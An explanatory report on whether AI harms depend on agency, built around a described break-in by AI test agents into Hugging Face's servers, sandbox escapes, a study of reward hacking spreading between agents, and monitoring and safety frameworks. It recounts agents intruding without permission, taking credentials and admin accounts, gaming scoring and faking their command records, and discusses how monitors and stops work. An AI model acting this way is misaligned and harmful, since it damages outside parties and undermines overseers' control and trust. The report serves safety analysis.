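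Investigators disagree about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company, in a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), treats the break-in as an attempt to steal the test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. METR's explanation is probably better, because its investigators read the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer motives from actions. However, METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

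Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One paused because it had no permission to touch an outside company's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

#### What they reached and what harm followed

Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials for its cloud services, private network and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went in less than 13 hours from one server to administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

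The harm was small compared with the access the agents had. They read no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests, although they also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens. Safety filters on leading commercial models blocked requests containing the attack records, so staff analysed the attack with an open model on their own computers.

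Every destructive cloud command the agents ran was a dry run, which simulates an action without performing it, according to Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline (Fortune, 2026). An agent can evidently take care not to damage a system while still entering it without permission.

#### Whether the break-in required agency

Speed doesn't explain why the break-in needed agents. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, spread over four and a half days. At 23 seconds per action, the typical delay in Tang and colleagues' contest, a human relay would need about 112 hours to carry them out, so three people working in shifts could have kept up.

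For a company testing a model's skills over a week, the break-in required agency because the testers wanted only a score. A person told to use a stranger's credentials on another company's servers would have had strong reasons to stop, and q would have been close to one.

The verdict applies to the whole set-up, not just the model. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in the company's public products.

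Anthropic found three similar escapes when it reviewed more than 141,000 security test runs. 北京商报 attributes them to badly configured isolation at an outside testing partner. Models reached real servers and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The rate was about one escape in 47,000 runs, but at that rate another 141,000 runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one more.

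### The pauses and the legal question

OpenAI paused some training in August, citing the break-in and the hacking ability of its upcoming Astra model. A second pause followed another escape on 20 September. An agent working on a search task was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot.

OpenAI stopped that training run, then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company explaining that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. The pause ended on 1 October.

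The September escape did no known harm. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. In July, by contrast, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came 11 days after they reached the internet. The newspaper also reports that the September model's training already penalised this kind of escape, though evidently not enough to prevent it.

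Legal action has been slower. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew where it came from. In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why the US was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the country's main law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. He added that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

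One reader replied in a blog comment that prosecutors had been able to prove intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which the law wasn't written for. The comment has no legal authority, but the difficulty it identifies is real. Because no person chose the harmful step, the case clearly belongs under "requires agency", but for the same reason it is hard to apply a law that requires someone to have chosen that step.

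### Cheating that spreads between agents

METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face case together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested one part of this, how cheating spreads from one agent to another.

The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In many experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' work.

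| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |

One added sentence could also start the cheating. Of 68 lone agents told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

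Warnings helped if they came early. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% cheated when the record labelled it as accepted.

Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

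The habit didn't always last. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again later in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). The gap shrank to 39% compared with 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The habit therefore seems much more likely to persist when an agent has the full conversation than when it has only short notes.

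Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

This harm needs several workers, because most of the cheating came from seeing another worker's cheating. It is less clear that the workers have to be agents. Two small open models that gave only single replies, with no tools, also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Cheating might spread in much the same way if an ordinary program collected single replies, recorded which ones passed and included them in the next request, since this would provide the shared state that the spread requires.

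### Why loss-of-control scenarios assume an agent

In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system pursues something its developers don't want, and people can't correct or stop it. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for this kind of event. The break-in helps explain why such scenarios nearly always involve persistence, state and tools.

A system without persistence finishes its answer and waits, so there is little to stop. An agent that keeps working has time to run out of permitted options and try ones that aren't permitted. OpenAI's technical report found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

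Stored state lets agents continue a project after any one run ends. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting stored notes may not stop a project either. OpenAI had erased the first message board by 8 July, but the research model had trained while that board existed, and its agents soon built another.

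Tools let an AI system carry out a harmful plan itself. These scenarios usually require the system to obtain computing power, money or credentials, or to interfere with the people monitoring it. A model that can only write text has to persuade someone to do these things. Bengio and colleagues' proposal for powerful AI without agency rests on similar reasoning.

The break-in fell well short of the worst scenarios because people could still end it. Most of the activity stopped as the agents' runs finished, and OpenAI's staff then shut down the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and restricted access to the research model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to fool the automated scoring. They learned to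 fake the record of their own commands, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such fakes, all small tests. The same technique would be more worrying in an agent that wanted to mislead its overseers.

### A misaligned model that only answers

A model without tools can still cause widespread harm if people act on what it writes. Suppose that people ask a model for code 10 million times a week, that one answer in 1,000 contains a security flaw, and that people use a tenth of the answers without checking them. They would install 1,000 flawed programs a week. If the model tends to make the same mistake each time, an attacker who finds the flaw in one program can exploit it in all the others.

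Biased advice could work the same way. Copies of a model share the same training, so they can push people in one direction without exchanging messages. In the political persuasion experiments, a single message shifted people's opinions. A model with a consistent slant and hundreds of millions of users could have a large effect, even if each answer looked reasonable.

Good evidence supports parts of this argument. Most of the simulated medical conversations in *TAF-MED* contained an unsafe answer, and most of the incidents Perez analysed involved non-agentic systems. Vaid's two open models show that a model can write deceptive code in a single reply. Such code is especially likely to get past a person because it passes the test the person would use to check it.

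The evidence that a model misleads people to pursue its own goal is much weaker. The medical answers were mistakes, the persuasion experiments measured what models can do when researchers ask them to persuade, and Vaid's models copied an example they were given. None of this shows that a misaligned model has used ordinary answers to steer large numbers of users. Such steering would also be hard to detect, since no single answer would prove it.

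A model that only answers can't see whether its advice worked, try again when someone fixes the flaw, or hide the evidence afterwards. Its developer can stop the bad answers by withdrawing the model, but flawed code it has already written stays in use until someone replaces it.

Much of the difference between these harms comes from whether a person acting on the model's output would stop them. Almost anyone would refuse to break into Hugging Face for a test score, but few people can spot a subtle flaw in code or a slight bias in advice. In those cases q, the chance that the person stops the harm, is close to zero, and the person carries it out without knowing. A widely used model can therefore cause serious unintended harm over a year through bad answers, without agency. Losing the ability to stop the system probably requires agency, unless people come to depend on its answers so heavily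 that they won't switch it off.

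## How to choose safeguards once the verdict is known

A safeguard can prevent a harm only if it acts on something the harm depends on. A model that refuses to undress a woman in a photograph prevents the harm, because the image itself is harmful. Refusing requests to clear a database would have helped Replit's customer less, because developers routinely make such requests. The substitution test shows what a harm depends on, and the table matches each result to the safeguards most likely to help.

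| What the harm depends on | Main safeguards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One response | Refusals and checks on the output | A fake nude image |
| A conversation | Checks on the whole exchange | Months of romance-baiting |
| Repetition | Limits on accounts and volume | Thousands of fake posts |
| Agency | Limited permissions, confirmation of irreversible actions, a way to stop | A deleted database |
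| A physical step | Controls outside the AI, such as screening DNA orders | A biological weapon |

The verdict also shows how much restricting agents could achieve. In the invented 30-step operation, an agent succeeded against about 545 targets in 100 hours and a human relay against about 30. Without agents, that actor would lose about 94% of the successes but could still achieve about 30 by chatting. A harm that agency amplifies therefore usually needs safeguards on chat as well. If a harm only looks agentic, restricting agents would prevent almost none of it.

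### Checks on responses and conversations

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or run a separate filter that checks each output before the user receives it. Both are much less effective when harmful and harmless uses look the same, as they often do in biology. Anthropic could show that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they might help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer rule out such help from its newest models, so it restricts a wide range of dual-use biology questions on some of them, including ones a vaccine researcher might ask.

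Reading the whole exchange can reveal more than reading one message. In Anthropic's experience, people who openly state a harmful aim tend to be less sophisticated. More careful users ask questions that look innocent until someone reads them together. Even a sincere explanation of what the work is for may be unreliable. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

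### Limits on repetition

A volume limit works only against harms that need volume. A limit of 200 emails a day would cut the AI's weekly output in the university phishing experiment from 3,200 to 1,000. But it would not stop an attacker who needs just one click, since 29 emails would very probably be enough.

What the provider counts also matters. The Kenyan operator asked for 50 posts at a time, and the Bangladeshi operation produced its 1,500 known headlines in about 100 batches. An office worker could easily send a chatbot that many requests in a month. A limit on requests would probably miss both operations, while a check for repeated use of the same template might find them. The check would also find shops that use a template for product descriptions, so someone would still have to look at the content.

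### Limits on what agents can do

Khoo and colleagues tie their controls to an agent's abilities rather than to particular tools. Many search tools do the same job, while a single connection to a code-hosting service may let an agent both read and change code. Rules for each tool would soon go out of date. Khoo and colleagues also expect significant risk to remain after an organisation applies several controls.

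Requests for confirmation are best saved for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending money, because repeated requests can wear people down. Confirmation doesn't help when the person confirming is the attacker.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, has separate safeguards for malicious users and misaligned models. For malicious users, it lists refusals that are hard to bypass, monitoring, and access limited to trusted people. For misaligned models, the options include human and AI oversight and a design that denies the model the permissions or persistence it would need to do the harm.

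OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool use, available reasoning and full sequence of activity. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI did not monitor every run that used tools. By August 2026, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools.

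Someone also has to act on an alert. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. By November, the company could stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Under the August targets, the decision to stop could take an hour from detection, far longer than the stop itself.

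At Hugging Face, the agents averaged roughly 160 recorded actions an hour over four and a half days. Stopping them after an hour would have prevented most of the break-in. But an hour is too long if one command can delete a database, so such a command needs a permission limit or a confirmation before it runs. An automatic stop can also save time, like the one described in the same news report, which halts a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

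Perez found that nobody stopped the AI system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents. Where stopping it had been possible, the missing means were mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional for informational harms. Agents are hard to stop partly because several companies may control different parts of the system, so the activity can continue elsewhere after one company shuts down its part.

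A stop button is also useless if nobody presses it. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed a man caught in an escalator without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. An organisation that runs agents therefore needs to decide in advance who should stop them and on what evidence.

### Controls outside the AI

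Someone trying to make a virus from its genetic sequence will usually have to order DNA. The supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work whether the design came from a chat model, an agent or a textbook, so they remain useful when the verdict is uncertain. They may need to improve as models do, because several models in *ABC-Bench* were better than experts at disguising a sequence from such checks.

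Other harms have similar bottlenecks. A company can require a second person to approve large transfers, which might have stopped the payment at Arup however convincing the deepfakes were. Governments can restrict the export of parts and equipment, although AI may help a buyer evade those restrictions.

### The procurement case GTG-27006

The Russian buyer who used Claude and browser agents to collect prices was a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. Anthropic calls the case GTG-27006. The buyer was trying to obtain German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers for use in space, and oxygen systems for aircrews. Other work included a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit and encryption systems.

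Claude looked up suppliers, wrote requests for quotes in three languages and drafted tender documents. Anthropic found the case hard to detect because the requests to Claude seemed "individually mundane", although other parts of the account gave them a different meaning.

| What one request showed | What the rest of the account showed |
|---|---|
| A buyer wanted magnetic sensors, supposedly for civilian biomedical work | The buyer worked for a design bureau and cited Russian government and defence customers for some orders |
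| A research organisation wanted a quote | The emails deliberately obscured who would use the goods |
| A company wanted prices for a list of parts | Briefings to the buyer's director described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls |

The briefings were not mundane, so a filter that read one request at a time might have caught them. But it would not have connected them to the quotes and supplier searches, which made up most of the practical work. Even with the full account, Anthropic could not confirm that every order was for a government or defence customer.

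Combining weak signs can make a check more accurate. Suppose that four features each appear in 90% of accounts used for illegal procurement and 10% of ordinary business accounts. If the features were independent, all four would appear together in 66% of the illegal accounts but only one in 10,000 of the ordinary ones. Real features tend to occur together, so the check would be less accurate. For example, an honest importer might use several languages, deal with foreign distributors and handle technical goods.

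Removing the browser agents would have slowed the price collection, but the buyer could still have used a chat model to find suppliers and write letters. The most suitable safeguards are therefore to review the whole account and to have suppliers and customs officials check where the goods will end up. Anthropic banned the account and added monitoring for attempts to open new ones.

### How safety frameworks and EU rules treat agency

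OpenAI's two frameworks treat agency differently. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. "Long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction that leads to severe harm, is only a research category. It matters mainly in combination with the tracked capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment because of concern about autonomy.

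Agency also affects some of the levels. In biology, a model can reach "High" through advice alone, but one route to "Critical" requires it to use tools and work without people. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases Astra's "Critical" rating on what the model can do with the right tools and access.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company meets Californian and EU requirements, treats loss of control as a separate risk. Its tiers for this risk depend on how autonomous a model is, how well it can deceive, and whether it might take unauthorised action. At the highest tier, a model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can evade control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

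Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also treats autonomy as a separate risk, with an "autonomy threat model" for misalignment in high-stakes settings. It assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately and distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* matches capability thresholds to the protections the company thinks the whole industry should adopt.

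Anthropic's commitments are narrower than those recommendations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that the company promises filters, access controls and security at its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. At the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, it mainly promises to disclose details of its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices. Its promise is therefore firmer for weapons, where advice alone may be enough to cause harm, than for sabotage, which is more likely to need agency. In practice, Anthropic goes further than its sabotage promise by using sandboxes and blocking filters internally.

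Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) extended the framework to misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It links this risk mainly to models that can greatly accelerate AI research, so autonomy is closer to something that increases other risks than to a separate category of risk. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

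The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, regardless of its tools. The European Commission can also designate other models, using criteria that include autonomy and access to tools. The Act's Code of Practice treats loss of control as a separate systemic risk.

The Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, such as some recruitment software. The requirement covers a general-purpose model only if it forms part of such a system. Perez found binding duties to stop AI in only 7 of 40 governance instruments from the US, Europe and Asia. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to keep or when the system could restart.

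Company frameworks also leave out many harms that need no agency, because they concentrate on disasters. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower bar, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If a million people each lost $1,000 to separate scams, they would also lose $1 billion in total, but not in a single incident. OpenAI relies on other policies and monitoring to address much of this harm.

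### What a wrong verdict costs

If a government or company wrongly decides that a harm requires agency when it takes only one model response, it may restrict agents and leave chat models without safeguards. For example, stopping Grok from posting images by itself would not have stopped users from making the images and posting them by hand. The mistake can also give false reassurance, because the number of harmful agent runs may fall while the harm continues through chat.

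The opposite mistake burdens people who ask harmless questions. Suppose that one in 10,000 questions comes from someone planning harm, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million questions, it would block 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if a single answer could help someone kill thousands of people. If the harm requires an agent, those 10,000 harmless questions go unanswered for little benefit, and the agent's actions may still get through because each one looks ordinary.

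Hugging Face's staff faced this kind of burden during the break-in, when filters on commercial models blocked their requests to analyse the attack. Better checks on who was asking might have let them use those models without giving everyone the same access.

An analyst who is unsure whether a harm requires agency can compare the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it does. If it doesn't, leaving chat models unguarded will lead to $50 million in losses. Guarding them costs $2 million either way. The expected loss from leaving them unguarded is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million, so guarding them is worthwhile if it prevents at least 40% of the losses, even though the harm probably requires agency.

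### When to repeat the assessment

A new tool can change a verdict even if the model stays the same, for example when a chatbot that could only ask for money gains access to the victim's account. A longer memory can matter too, particularly if the harm used to depend on a person carrying information between sessions.

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reassesses a model if a significant change in how people can use it makes the earlier assessment out of date. It also assesses minor updates that bring unexpectedly large improvements and agents that are substantially more capable than earlier systems, including agents it uses only internally. It treats the result of any single test of a leading model as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better software around the model may reveal more.

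A fall in price can matter as much as an improvement in skill. The median cost of solving the Zero Energy range fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If defenders stop 98% of attacks, an attacker with $10,000 would have about a 37% chance of succeeding at least once at the older price and about 70% at the newer one. A verdict based on the older price could be wrong within months.

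Changes outside a company can also justify a new assessment. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, the company's own model adds less to what attackers can already do. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements in that situation, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.
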